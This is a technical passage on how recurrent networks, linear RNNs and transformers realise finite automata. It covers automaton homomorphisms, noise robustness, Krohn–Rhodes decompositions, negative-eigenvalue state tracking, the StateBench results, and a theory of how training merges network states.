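The network maps onto both the counter and the parity machine. The two descriptions are consistent because the parity machine is itself a quotient of the counter. The transitions alone don't determine which machine the network "really" runs. If the network outputs whether the count is odd, the parity machine is minimal and the counter keeps a distinction that never affects an answer. If it outputs whether the count is divisible by 4, only the counter predicts every answer, though the parity machine correctly predicts "no" whenever the count is odd.

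Sometimes neither of two state maps refines the other. For example, a network that counts modulo 6 maps onto a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3, and neither map refines the other. Together the two counts determine the count modulo 6, so two small, separate machines can describe the network as fully as one larger machine.

Merging any states of a minimal automaton either puts two different outputs in one class or makes some letter lead from one class to two. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) found signs of such merging in trained networks. They trained about 500 recurrent networks, each on a different regular language, and then trained classifiers to read the state of the minimal automaton from the network's state. The classifiers weren't very accurate, nonlinear ones did no better than linear ones, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Accuracy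 rose when Michalenko and colleagues combined a few of the automaton's states into one "superstate". Fewer classes are easier to predict, but the chosen mergers also gave higher accuracy than random ones.

The merged machines are nondeterministic (a letter may lead to several states) and accept every string in the language plus some extra ones. They do not contradict Knorozova and Ronca's Proposition 2, by which an exact network must have a homomorphism onto the minimal automaton, because these networks only had to reach a threshold accuracy. If a network truly treats two states of the minimal automaton as one, it must make an error on any continuation that separates them, but the test strings may seldom contain such a continuation.

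### The one-state machine and the network itself

The maps at both ends of the ordering are uninformative. The coarsest map sends every network state to a single machine state. It satisfies the one-step equation for any network, but it preserves outputs only if the output never changes. The finest is the identity map, which merges no states and preserves every output, but the resulting machine is the network itself.

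In exact arithmetic the identity map usually leads to an infinite machine, but on a computer finite precision makes every network a finite automaton, though usually a vast one. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) extends the point to transformers that work with a growing transcript, provided that precision and the visible window are both bounded. The state that enters each step then comes from a finite set, however much text the system stores outside that window. Showing that any of these systems is equivalent to a finite automaton is therefore informative only when the automaton is far smaller than the one that finite precision alone would give.

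Blair and Pollack turned this into a practical test. They trained networks with two recurrent neurons on seven small data sets of binary strings, rounded the state space to a grid, and ran the splitting procedure, which always stops on a grid. They then repeated the procedure on a finer grid to see whether the automaton grew.

| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton for the data |
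|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| N6 after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| N6 after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), N6 classified all its training strings correctly, but its automaton grew more than fivefold on the finer grid, which suggests that most of those states came from the grid. By 600 epochs the network gave three states at both resolutions. Blair and Pollack call this agreement strong empirical evidence, not a proof. They also needed the finer grid because the coarse one made N5's automaton too large.

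A useful map therefore has to be small and preserve outputs. The minimal automaton is the smallest one that preserves outputs, but it can still be large. If a task needs a million classes of pasts, any exact state map that preserves outputs will have at least a million classes.

### Noise and attractors

Proposition 2 establishes the classes only among the states that a network reaches, and those states may be isolated points. Casey's theorem gives each state of the minimal machine a closed region with nonempty interior, but it requires the stronger assumption that the network performs its computation robustly.

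"Robustly" here means in the presence of noise. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) describes Casey's setting, in which the state at each step may land anywhere within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the point the exact rule gives, and the network must still accept and reject correctly. The sets of accepting and rejecting network states must both be closed. Casey allows noise because rounding on a digital computer already produces some.

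If the exact rule takes the network to $x$, noise could have put it at any nearby point instead, and its answers from there must still be right. A small ball around $x$ therefore belongs to the same class, so the class has a nonempty interior. The class is also closed because each step is continuous. If every state in a convergent sequence leads to acceptance after the same continuation, so does the limit.

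Casey also proved that, under noise, if a letter leaves a machine state unchanged, as 0 does in parity, the network must have an attractor for that letter. An attractor is a set that nearby states approach as the letter repeats. In the $\tanh$ parity neuron, repeated 0s draw the state towards an attractor at 0.958 or −0.958, depending on the state's initial sign, and repeated 1s draw it towards an alternation between these two values.

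An exact homomorphism doesn't make a network robust, even if its classes are large. The quarter-turn network has no attractors. Its letter 0 leaves every point where it is, so an error in the state never shrinks. A map that sends the quarter of the plane centred on each count's position to that count, leaving out the boundary lines, is an exact homomorphism with large classes. But if noise turns the state by an extra 0.01 radians at each step, the errors add up, and after 79 letters the state is in the wrong quarter.

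Tiňo and colleagues instead assume that a network without noise exactly mimics a finite machine that has no redundant or unreachable states. It follows, as with Proposition 2, that grouping the network's accessible states by their future outputs gives the original machine, with only the state names changed.

They also ask which points of the whole state space are equivalent to a given machine state. For each test string, the points that give the right outputs form an open set. The equivalent points are those that pass every test, so they form an intersection of infinitely many open sets, which need not be open. Proposition 2 needs only finitely many tests because it covers only states already equivalent to some machine state, whereas a point elsewhere in the space may be equivalent to none. If this set isn't open, it contains a state with inequivalent states arbitrarily close by, and an arbitrarily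 small disturbance there can make the network fail. Casey's noise assumption rules this out for the states the network reaches.

Their account of attractors is therefore more cautious. Exact mimicry implies that when a letter loops at a machine state, repeating it keeps the network in that state's region, and that when a letter cycles through several machine states, the network visits their regions in turn. It doesn't imply that there are attractors, though they always appeared in the experiments, which used networks with two or three recurrent neurons. Every loop had an attracting fixed point near a corner of the state space, a cycle of two states had an attracting orbit of period two, and a cycle of five had one of period five. For loops, they proved that an attracting fixed point exists near a corner if the loop's region gathers around that corner in a suitable way and the weights are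 large enough.

Training with noise appears to help networks reach this condition. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that noise in the activation function led networks to form discrete clusters of states. The networks always recovered from small random disturbances, and they stayed accurate on strings several orders of magnitude longer than the training strings.

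### Nearby states with different futures

The definition of a congruence doesn't involve distance, so two nearby vectors can belong to different classes, and two distant vectors can belong to the same one. A group of nearby vectors is therefore not necessarily a machine state, even when the clusters are well separated.

In the two-neuron parity network, the closest vectors are not equivalent. The two "odd" vectors, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are about 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from the "even" vector $(0,0)$. Merging the closest pair would put an odd state with the even one and produce the wrong machine.

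Distance can fail more badly when a network is chaotic, so that small differences between states grow exponentially. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* illustrates this with a simple system that, at each step, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. It outputs A below 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3, and C above 2/3. If one copy starts at 0.2 and another at 0.2001, the gap between them doubles with each step, but their outputs match through the tenth step. After the eleventh, the copies are at 0.6 and 0.8048, so they output B and C. Starting them closer together would delay this split but not prevent it.

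Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three $\tanh$ units and no inputs. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after fifty they had spread across the whole region that the network's state moves through. Dividing the state space into smaller cells doesn't help, because states that share a cell eventually go to different ones. The network is deterministic, but it looks like a nondeterministic machine to an observer who records only the cells.

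Blair and Pollack's N5 has the opposite problem. Its states look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, but splitting by outputs and transitions still produced a seven-state automaton. Clustering often does work on small tasks, and Tiňo and colleagues found that the regions in their networks were generally connected and simple in shape. Whether it has worked for a particular network depends on the transitions, so one has to check the clusters against them. (The methods themselves come later, with automaton extraction.)

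Networks with nearly the same weights can induce very different classes. After 371 epochs, Blair and Pollack's network N4 had learned its training set, and the splitting procedure produced automata with up to 2,564 states on the finer grid. One epoch later, the weights had moved by 0.004, and the procedure stopped after three rounds with an automaton of four states.

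## Which machines an architecture can carry

By Proposition 2, a network that reproduces a behaviour exactly has a homomorphism onto the minimal automaton for that behaviour. One can therefore ask whether a network's architecture allows such a homomorphism before searching for it. The answer depends on how the automaton's input letters act on its states, and Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem reduces those actions to a few basic ones.

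### Flip-flops and simple groups

A cascade is a sequence of semiautomata in which each component reads the input letter and the current states of the components before it, but not those after it. For example, a cascade of two parity machines can count 1s modulo 4. The first flips on every 1, and the second flips on a 1 only when the first is in its "odd" state, like a carry in binary addition. Their two states together give the count in binary.

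The Krohn–Rhodes theorem covers every semiautomaton. For each one, there is a cascade with an invariant set that has a homomorphism onto it, and the cascade needs only these components:

- A flip-flop is a one-bit memory. Its states are "low" and "high", and its letters are "set" (go to high), "reset" (go to low) and "read" (stay put).
- A simple-group machine has the elements of a finite simple group as both its states and its letters, and each letter multiplies the current state. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so these machines are reversible. A simple group is one that can't be broken down into smaller groups. Counters modulo a prime number are examples. The smallest example in which order matters consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

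A machine that needs only flip-flops is called group-free, or aperiodic. A machine is aperiodic exactly when, for every string $w$, there is some $n$ such that $n$ copies of $w$ and $n+1$ copies have the same effect on every state. The latch meets this condition because a second 1 changes nothing, but parity does not, because one more 1 always changes the state. A machine that reports whether there have been exactly sixteen 1s also meets it, since its state need not change after the seventeenth 1.

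The languages of group-free automata are called star-free. One can build them from single letters with "or", "followed by" and "not", but without the unlimited repetition used in Kleene's regular events.

### Neurons as components

Knorozova and Ronca define neural versions of both components in terms of intervals. Their basic neuron has the rule

$$f(x,v) = \alpha(wx + v),$$

where $x$ is the neuron's state, $w$ is its recurrent weight and $\alpha$ is sign or $\tanh$. A feedforward network computes the number $v$ from the external input and the states of earlier neurons.

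A flip-flop neuron has two disjoint closed intervals of states, $X_{\text{low}}$ and $X_{\text{high}}$, and three disjoint closed intervals of inputs, each of nonzero length, for "set", "reset" and "read". From any state in either interval, a "set" input must lead into $X_{\text{high}}$ and a "reset" input into $X_{\text{low}}$. A "read" input must keep the state in the interval it is in.

A group neuron has one state interval $X_i$ and one input interval $V_j$ for each element of the group, and $f(X_i, V_j)$ must lie inside $X_{i \circ j}$, the interval for the product. In both cases, the map from each state interval to its name is a homomorphism. The gap between the closed intervals makes the map continuous. Because the input intervals have width, the feedforward network only has to produce $v$ approximately.

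A flip-flop neuron is easiest to understand when $\alpha$ is the sign function and $w$ is positive. The state is then always $+1$ or $-1$, so the recurrent term $wx$ is $+w$ or $-w$. An input smaller than $w$ in magnitude can't change the sign of the sum, so the neuron holds its state. A larger input determines the sign, so it sets or resets the state.

With $\tanh$, the weight $w$ must be greater than 1. If it is smaller, the function $\tanh(wx+v)$ has only one fixed point for each $v$, and repeated "read" inputs would draw the low and high states to the same value.

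### Why positive weights rule out parity

Knorozova and Ronca prove that cascades of sign or $\tanh$ neurons with positive recurrent weights can implement every group-free regular function, and no other regular function. The first half of the result follows from the definitions. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem decomposes the group-free automaton into a cascade of flip-flops, a flip-flop neuron replaces each flip-flop, and a feedforward network approximates the output function.

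The negative half depends on what happens when the same input repeats. A single $\tanh$ neuron then updates its state $h$ to $\tanh(wh + v)$, where $v$ is constant. If $w$ is positive, a larger state always leads to a larger next state, so every later step moves the state in the same direction as the first. Because the state also stays between −1 and 1, it must converge. For example, with $w = 2$ and $v = 0.5$, a neuron that starts at −1 moves to −0.905, −0.864 and −0.842, and settles near −0.802.

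The second neuron in the cascade also reads the first one's state, so its input varies but converges. Suppose the second neuron's state kept swinging across some interval. At the limiting input, the neuron has at most three fixed points, so the interval contains a point $c$ that the step moves, say upwards. Once the input is close enough to its limit, the step still moves $c$ upwards. Since the step preserves order, any state above $c$ then stays above $c$, so the swinging stops. The same reasoning applies to each later neuron, so the state of the whole cascade converges.

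Now let the repeated letter be 1, and suppose $\psi$ is a homomorphism onto the parity machine. The one-step equation forces $\psi$ to alternate between "even" and "odd" along a convergent sequence of states. A continuous $\psi$ can't do this, because it must be constant near the limit.

This contradiction requires the limit to be in the invariant set, since $\psi$ is defined only there. If the limit is outside the set, we can look at the outputs instead. They are a continuous function of the state, so they also converge and can't alternate between two answers a fixed distance apart.

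For other machines, the published proof needs a small correction. It relies on a lemma that any machine that isn't group-free has a single letter which, when repeated, keeps changing the state forever. This is false for the machine that accepts strings made of copies of $abab$. That machine isn't group-free, because the string $ab$ moves it back and forth between two states. But $aa$ and $bb$ both send it to a dead state, so repeating either letter alone doesn't keep changing the state. The theorem still holds, because the proof can repeat the string $ab$ instead. A neuron's combined step over a string still preserves order, so the states at the ends of successive copies converge as before.

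The theorem concerns regular functions, which leaves open whether these cascades can do something that no finite automaton can. In their later paper, Knorozova and Ronca rule this out for $\tanh$ cascades and functions with an identity letter, which is a letter that never affects the output. Repeating that letter draws each neuron to a fixed point, and the fixed points fall into three zones. An automaton with $3^n$ states can therefore compute any such function that a cascade of $n$ neurons can. For ten neurons that is 59,049 states, and the bound holds however precisely the neurons store their values.

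### Negative weights and loops

A negative weight reverses order, so the state can alternate. With $w=-2$ and no input, a $\tanh$ neuron that starts at −1 goes to 0.964, then −0.959, and keeps changing sign. Knorozova and Ronca call this a toggle neuron. It has "set" and "reset" as before, but "toggle" replaces "read". One such neuron can compute whether the length of a string is even, which no group-free machine can do.

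Parity is harder, because the state must flip on 1 and hold on 0. When a sign neuron's input is too weak to override its state, a positive weight on the state makes it hold and a negative weight makes it flip, so no single neuron can do both. Knorozova and Ronca conjectured that neither sign nor $\tanh$ neurons of this additive kind can implement a true group machine. The $\tanh$ parity neuron described earlier avoids the problem by multiplying its state by its input, so the input's sign determines whether the state holds or flips.

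Loops between neurons remove the restriction. By Letichevsky's theorem, flip-flops alone can implement every semiautomaton if they can read one another's states in both directions. Two are enough to track whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd. Both hold their states when the input is 0. When it is 1, the first takes the opposite of the second's state, and the second takes the first's old state. Starting from (low, low), successive 1s move the pair to (high, low), (high, high), (low, high) and back to (low, low), so the two states agree when the number of 1s is even and differ when it is odd. Each neuron only sets, resets or holds its state, but the loop makes the pair cycle through four states. Knorozova and Ronca use Letichevsky's theorem to show that recurrent networks of $\tanh$ neurons with unrestricted connections can implement every regular function.

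### Linear recurrent networks

Many newer language models use recurrent layers that are linear in the state, because computers can then process a long string in parallel. Such a layer has the rule

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

where $H$ is a matrix that holds the state, and the input $x_t$ determines the matrices $A$ and $B$. What matters here is the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches the directions it leaves unturned. In Mamba, a widely used design, $A$ is diagonal. In DeltaNet, it is $I - \beta kk^\top$, which multiplies the direction of the unit vector $k$ by $1-\beta$ and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. The standard versions of both keep every eigenvalue between 0 and 1.

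*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear RNNs can't compute parity in finite precision if their state-transition matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues. If the matrix for the letter 1 has only such eigenvalues, repeated 1s make the state converge or diverge without alternating. The stored numbers eventually stop changing, while the correct answer changes with every 1. The paper defines implementing an automaton by the homomorphism equation without the continuity requirement, and finite precision plays a similar role to continuity.

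A layer can compute parity with one negative eigenvalue. Its state is a single number $h$ that starts at 0, stays the same when the input is 0, and becomes $1-h$ when the input is 1. To count modulo 3, some product of the layer's matrices must have a complex eigenvalue, which corresponds to a rotation, because real eigenvalues allow at most an alternation between two values. Diagonal and triangular matrices with real entries never produce a complex eigenvalue.

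DeltaNet's matrix can have a negative eigenvalue if $\beta$ can go up to 2. At $\beta=2$ the matrix is a reflection, and swapping two coordinates is a reflection. Products of swaps give every permutation of the coordinates, so a layer whose matrices are products of enough such reflections can implement any machine whose transition monoid is a group. Grazzi and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to stack these layers into networks that can recognize any regular language, although the number of layers may be exponential in the number of states.

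They then trained models on strings of length 3 to 40 and tested them on lengths 40 to 256. These are the best scores from three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
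| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 |

The pattern fits the theory well. Negative eigenvalues let both designs solve parity, but only DeltaNet, whose matrices aren't diagonal, does well on modular arithmetic.

### Four levels of difficulty

A model might have to track more than parity and similar properties. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite machines by their Krohn–Rhodes components into four nested levels, each matching a way of assigning values to variables in a program.

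| Level | Components | Programming example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | latches | `let x = 4`, never changed |
| aperiodic | flip-flops | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| soluble | flip-flops and counters modulo primes | `x = x + 5` |
| general | any simple group as well | `x, y = y, x` |

A latch suits a constant because nothing can undo the first write. A flip-flop allows overwriting, but the new value doesn't depend on the old one. In the third example, the new value does depend on the old one. In the fourth, the variables swap values, so the order of operations matters, as it does for shuffles.

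Transformers reach higher levels as their numerical precision grows. With a fixed number of bits, transformers with standard (softmax) attention handle exactly the r-trivial machines, though some ways of adding floating-point numbers let them handle slightly more. With extra precision only in the sums inside attention, transformers handle some but not all aperiodic machines.

The highest-placed architecture is an idealised transformer that averages equally over the best-matching positions and whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It handles every soluble machine and, if the standard circuit-complexity conjecture $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ is true, no others. The extra bits let it count how often each letter has occurred and then reduce the counts modulo a prime.

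Gated DeltaNet, which adds a factor that can shrink the state, also has two versions. The version with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 covers all four levels, even at fixed precision. The version with non-negative eigenvalues covers every aperiodic machine and some periodic ones, but its exact place among the levels is still unknown.

That last result seems to contradict the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, but their proof assumes that multiplication is exact. Suppose instead that the computer stores every number as a whole number of twenty-fifths and rounds each product. Take $k = \tfrac15(-3,4)$ and $\beta=1$. DeltaNet's matrix then sends a state $(x,y)$ to

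$$\left(\frac{16x+12y}{25},\; \frac{12x+9y}{25}\right).$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so in exact arithmetic applying it a second time changes nothing. The state $\tfrac{1}{25}(9,8)$ goes to $\tfrac{1}{25}(9.6,\,7.2)$ and stays there. With rounding, each product is rounded to the nearest twenty-fifth before the products are added. In units of $\tfrac{1}{25}$, the products for the first coordinate are $16\cdot 9/25 = 5.76$ and $12\cdot 8/25 = 3.84$, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10. The second coordinate is $4+3=7$ by the same method. So $(9,8)$ goes to $(10,7)$, the next step takes $(10,7)$ back to $(9,8)$, and the state alternates forever. Setting $\beta=0$ for the letter 0 leaves the state unchanged, so the same layer can track parity.

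Even with rounding, no coordinate of a diagonal network with non-negative multipliers can alternate under a repeated letter, because each coordinate evolves separately and rounding preserves order. The matrix above mixes two coordinates, and one rises while the other falls.

The eigenvalues of the matrices for single letters can be misleading, even in exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* assigns the letters $a$ and $b$ two shearing matrices whose eigenvalues all equal 1. The sixth power of the matrices' product is the identity, so a general linear network can use them to recognise copies of $abab$.

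### StateBench

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of state-tracking problems at all four levels. Each problem gives 2 to 16 variables their initial values, applies between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and asks for the final values. The researchers start with a general problem that contains swaps. They replace each swap with an increment to get a soluble problem, or with the value it would have copied to get an aperiodic one. For an r-trivial problem, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, which makes the levels easier to compare.

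The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on up to 64,000.

| Architecture | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | learned, but fails on longer problems | fails on longer problems | not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | perfect at all lengths | perfect at all lengths | learned, but fails just past training lengths |
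| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | perfect at all lengths | perfect at all lengths | holds to about 10 times the training length |

The transformers' failures depended on how they encoded position. Those with rotary position embeddings did not fail until about ten times the training length, while those with no position encoding degraded immediately. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

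Models trained on ordinary text did worse. Two models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version of it, answered multiple-choice questions with five options. Both did well on r-trivial problems and reached about 90% on aperiodic ones, but they scored at chance on general problems of every length. The same problem was much easier when worded as a list of "magic numbers" than as edits to spreadsheet cells, especially for small models.

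Four recent commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final values. They did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but on soluble and general ones their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read). These results don't measure what the models' architectures can express, because a model that writes out intermediate steps isn't limited to a single pass through its layers.

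The harder levels probably matter for real programs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures the share of steps in a run at which changing a variable could affect the final output. This share is typically 8% for r-trivial and aperiodic problems and about 75% for the other two levels. Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, cluster at very low and very high values, so many of them resemble the harder problems.

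### What training finds

An expressivity theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Nowak and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether gradient-based training would find them. In StateBench, the gap between what a model can express and what it learns is widest for transformers on r-trivial problems. Even a fixed-precision transformer can solve these for inputs of every length, but the trained ones didn't. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can carry every finite machine, but when trained on general problems it also failed on long inputs.

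Test results can also exceed what the theory guarantees. The version with non-negative eigenvalues solved soluble problems with 64,000 assignments, although the theory so far guarantees only that it can carry some soluble machines. It may rely on rounding, or it may use a method that fails on still longer strings. The test scores are consistent with both explanations.

How a task presents its steps also affects what models learn. Grazzi and colleagues trained models to combine rearrangements of five objects. When every input was a single swap or no change, one DeltaNet layer with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully. With arbitrary rearrangements, every model's accuracy on whole sequences reached zero before length 30. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet work up to about length 200, or 50 rearrangements. This fits the fact that one DeltaNet step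 can perform one swap, and rearranging five objects can take four swaps.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) moved the task closer to ordinary language-model training. They trained models to predict the next token in Python sessions that shuffled five variables and occasionally printed some of them. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables in all five training runs and generalised to longer sessions, but DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues and a transformer of the same size did not.

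Siems and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the trained network. Only one of its heads (parallel units within a layer) consistently set $\beta$ to 2, the value that gives a reflection. When they scaled that head's $\beta$ down until its eigenvalues were non-negative, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. Doing the same to any other head in that layer had no effect.

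## How training merges states into a finite machine

If every training string has at most ten letters, a network that answers all of them correctly has zero training loss, even if it fails on every longer string. Yet van Rossem and Saxe found that recurrent networks trained on parity with only short strings sometimes work at every length tested. Their explanation is that gradient descent can make different strings lead to the same network state, and that enough of these mergers turn the network into a finite machine.

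### From a tree to a finite machine

Their network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer. They trained it on all roughly 2,000 binary strings up to length 10, using plain gradient descent on the squared error, small initial weights and no regularisation. At every epoch they extracted an automaton from the hidden vectors, treating two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was below 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.

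At first the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs, because small weights give similar vectors for all strings. As the training error fell, it grew into a complete binary tree with a separate state for every training string. Such a tree amounts to a memorised list of answers, and it does not determine the outputs for longer strings because its outermost states have no successors. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state already in the automaton. The error on longer strings, which had not improved while the tree was growing, then dropped suddenly for all lengths at once.

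For parity, being right on short strings can guarantee being right on strings of every length. Suppose that merged vectors are exactly equal, that the network is right on all strings up to length 10, and that each state can be reached by some string of at most nine letters. Label each state with its output. If $w$ is a string of at most nine letters that reaches state $q$, then $w0$ and $w1$ are training strings of at most ten letters, so the network's outputs after them are correct. Reading 0 in state $q$ therefore keeps the label, and reading 1 flips it. This makes the labelling a homomorphism onto the parity machine, so the network is right on every string.

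The assumption that short strings reach every state is necessary. A finite machine that counts letters as well as 1s could be correct on strings up to length 10 and output 0 for all longer ones. Van Rossem and Saxe write that training on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton is enough, but this is too short in general because the learned automaton may be much larger. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen and Ma, 2025) proves a guarantee for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest automaton consistent with the data. If the task's automaton has $n$ states, that learner needs strings up to length $2n-2$, which is 2 for parity. Gradient descent doesn't reliably pick the smallest automaton, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

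### When two states merge

Hidden vectors have many dimensions, so thousands of them are unlikely to merge by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings have the same target, and the network is right on one and wrong on the other. Moving the second string's vector towards the first string's also moves its output towards the correct answer, and this can be the fastest way to reduce the loss.

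Suppose two strings have vectors a small distance $d$ apart, and $N$ continuations follow both strings in the training data. Assume that, for each continuation, the final output is a smooth function of the vector where the continuation starts. Over a small distance this function is nearly linear, so the two outputs differ by roughly a slope times $d$. If $s^2$ is the average squared slope over the continuations, the average squared gap between outputs is about $s^2d^2$.

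When the targets agree, training must bring $s^2d^2$ to zero, either by shrinking the distance or by flattening the slopes. With one continuation and equal learning rates, the relevant loss is $\tfrac12 s^2d^2$. Gradient descent then changes $d$ at the rate $-s^2d$ and $s$ at the rate $-d^2s$. Both $d^2$ and $s^2$ fall at the rate $2s^2d^2$, so the difference between them never changes. In the general model the constant quantity is

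$$A = d^2 - K s^2,$$

where $K$ is proportional to $N$ and also depends on how fast the vectors and the slopes learn. More continuations favour a merger because all of them act on the distance, while each slope learns from only one.

By the end of training, the gap between the outputs matches the gap between the targets, so $s^2d^2 = T$, where $T$ is the average squared difference between the targets. Combining the two equations gives the final distance:

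$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + KT}.$$

If the targets ever differ, $T$ is positive and so is the final distance. If they always agree, the final $d^2$ is $A$ when $A$ is positive and 0 when $A$ is negative. Here are three cases with $K=1$.

| Initial distance | Initial slope | Targets | $A$ | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | agree | −0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | agree | 0.99 | 0.995 |
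| 0.1 | 1 | differ by 1 | −0.99 | 0.788 |

So a merger requires two things: the targets must agree after every shared continuation, and the vectors must start close together relative to the slopes. The second requirement depends on string length. Suppose that at the start of training, each step of the network shrinks distances by an average factor $G < 1$. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that $d^2$ then starts out proportional to $G^m$ and $s^2$ to $G^n$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter string and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. The requirement that $A$ be negative becomes

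$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data every string has its own target, so $n=0$. Longer strings, smaller initial weights and more data should therefore all make mergers easier. (The effects can conflict. If the data contain all strings up to some length, each extra letter in $m$ roughly halves $N$, so longer strings merge more easily only if $G$ is below about one half.)

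### Testing the condition

Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of states that merged during parity training, and in every pair the two states agreed on all future outputs. I don't think this is strong evidence for the theory. If two parity states differ in any future output, they already need different outputs before any further input, and a network can't easily produce different outputs from nearly identical vectors. I would therefore expect any network that fits the training data to pass this test, whatever caused its states to merge.

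The predictions about length, weights and data are more informative. As predicted, mergers began only once the shorter string reached a certain length. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks over a grid of initial weight scales and data set sizes. All of the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect once the initial weights were small enough and the data set was large enough. The number of states fell at the same threshold. The average distance between states never decreased during training, so a general shrinkage of the state space can't explain the mergers.

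Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, reported some earlier evidence for merging. They compared two networks with the same accuracy on held-out data and extracted a more accurate automaton from the one trained longer. They suggested that training beyond convergence might itself merge similar states.

The scale of the initial weights seems to have a less consistent effect in transformers. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that with very large initial weights, nearly all runs ended in the solution that fails on longer inputs. This fits the direction of van Rossem and Saxe's prediction. But with very small weights, runs reached each solution about half the time, and intermediate scales had no consistent effect.

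### Redundant states

The trained parity network had far more than two states. The merger condition predicts some of these extra states, because short strings may fail it even when enough longer ones satisfy it. Many pairs of longer strings also met the condition but did not merge. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these pairs never came close enough during training to interact.

The loss does not remove the extra states, because once every transition leads to an existing state, the network can already be right on inputs of any length, and merging two more equivalent states would not improve its answers. Van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a fast way to minimise an automaton, and obtained exactly the two-state parity machine.

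Different training runs could therefore produce different automata that all minimise to the same machine. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that this matters for neuroscience, where two animals might learn equivalent algorithms with different internal states. Similarly, researchers who compare networks state by state could find differences that do not affect behaviour.

### Why the tree comes first

The model so far predicts that vectors with the same future only move closer together, which doesn't explain why the network first builds a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the tree to differences in learning speed. A string of length 10 passes through the recurrent weights ten times, and each pass contributes to the gradient, so its vector should move about five times as fast as the vector for a string of length 2. If both vectors drift in the same direction, the faster one moves further, and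 the distance between them grows before it shrinks.

A second set of equations modelled this by letting the two vectors move at different speeds. In numerical solutions, pairs with the same future first separated and then merged, but the initial separation did not occur when the speeds were equal. In the trained network, too, pairs with a larger difference in length separated more often before merging, and mergers of such pairs accounted for the whole fall in the number of states.

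### Other tasks and networks

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with up to seven states and found similar results. Replacing ReLU with $\tanh$ made little qualitative difference. Although its training was noisier, even a network with a jump in its output function behaved similarly, so strict continuity may not be necessary.

The evidence for merging is weaker in transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and counted the distinct hidden vectors and attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others). The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent networks, but the hidden vectors showed no clear merging. The count depended heavily on the distance threshold. A much larger threshold gave a single state at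 every epoch, and a much smaller one gave the maximum possible number. Because the task's inputs have a fixed length, the merging of attention patterns doesn't explain how a transformer could handle longer strings.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory treats hidden vectors and output functions as if gradient descent could adjust each one freely. In a real recurrent network, the same weights produce all of them, so changing one state changes others. The theory also considers only two nearby states at a time, assumes they move only along the line between them, and leaves out noise, regularisation and architecture-specific effects. The linear approximation was fairly accurate, since for pairs that merged the next term was on average at least ten times smaller. But because $C$ is unknown, the theory predicts only the direction of each factor's effect, not the weight scale or amount of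 data at which a network will start to generalise.

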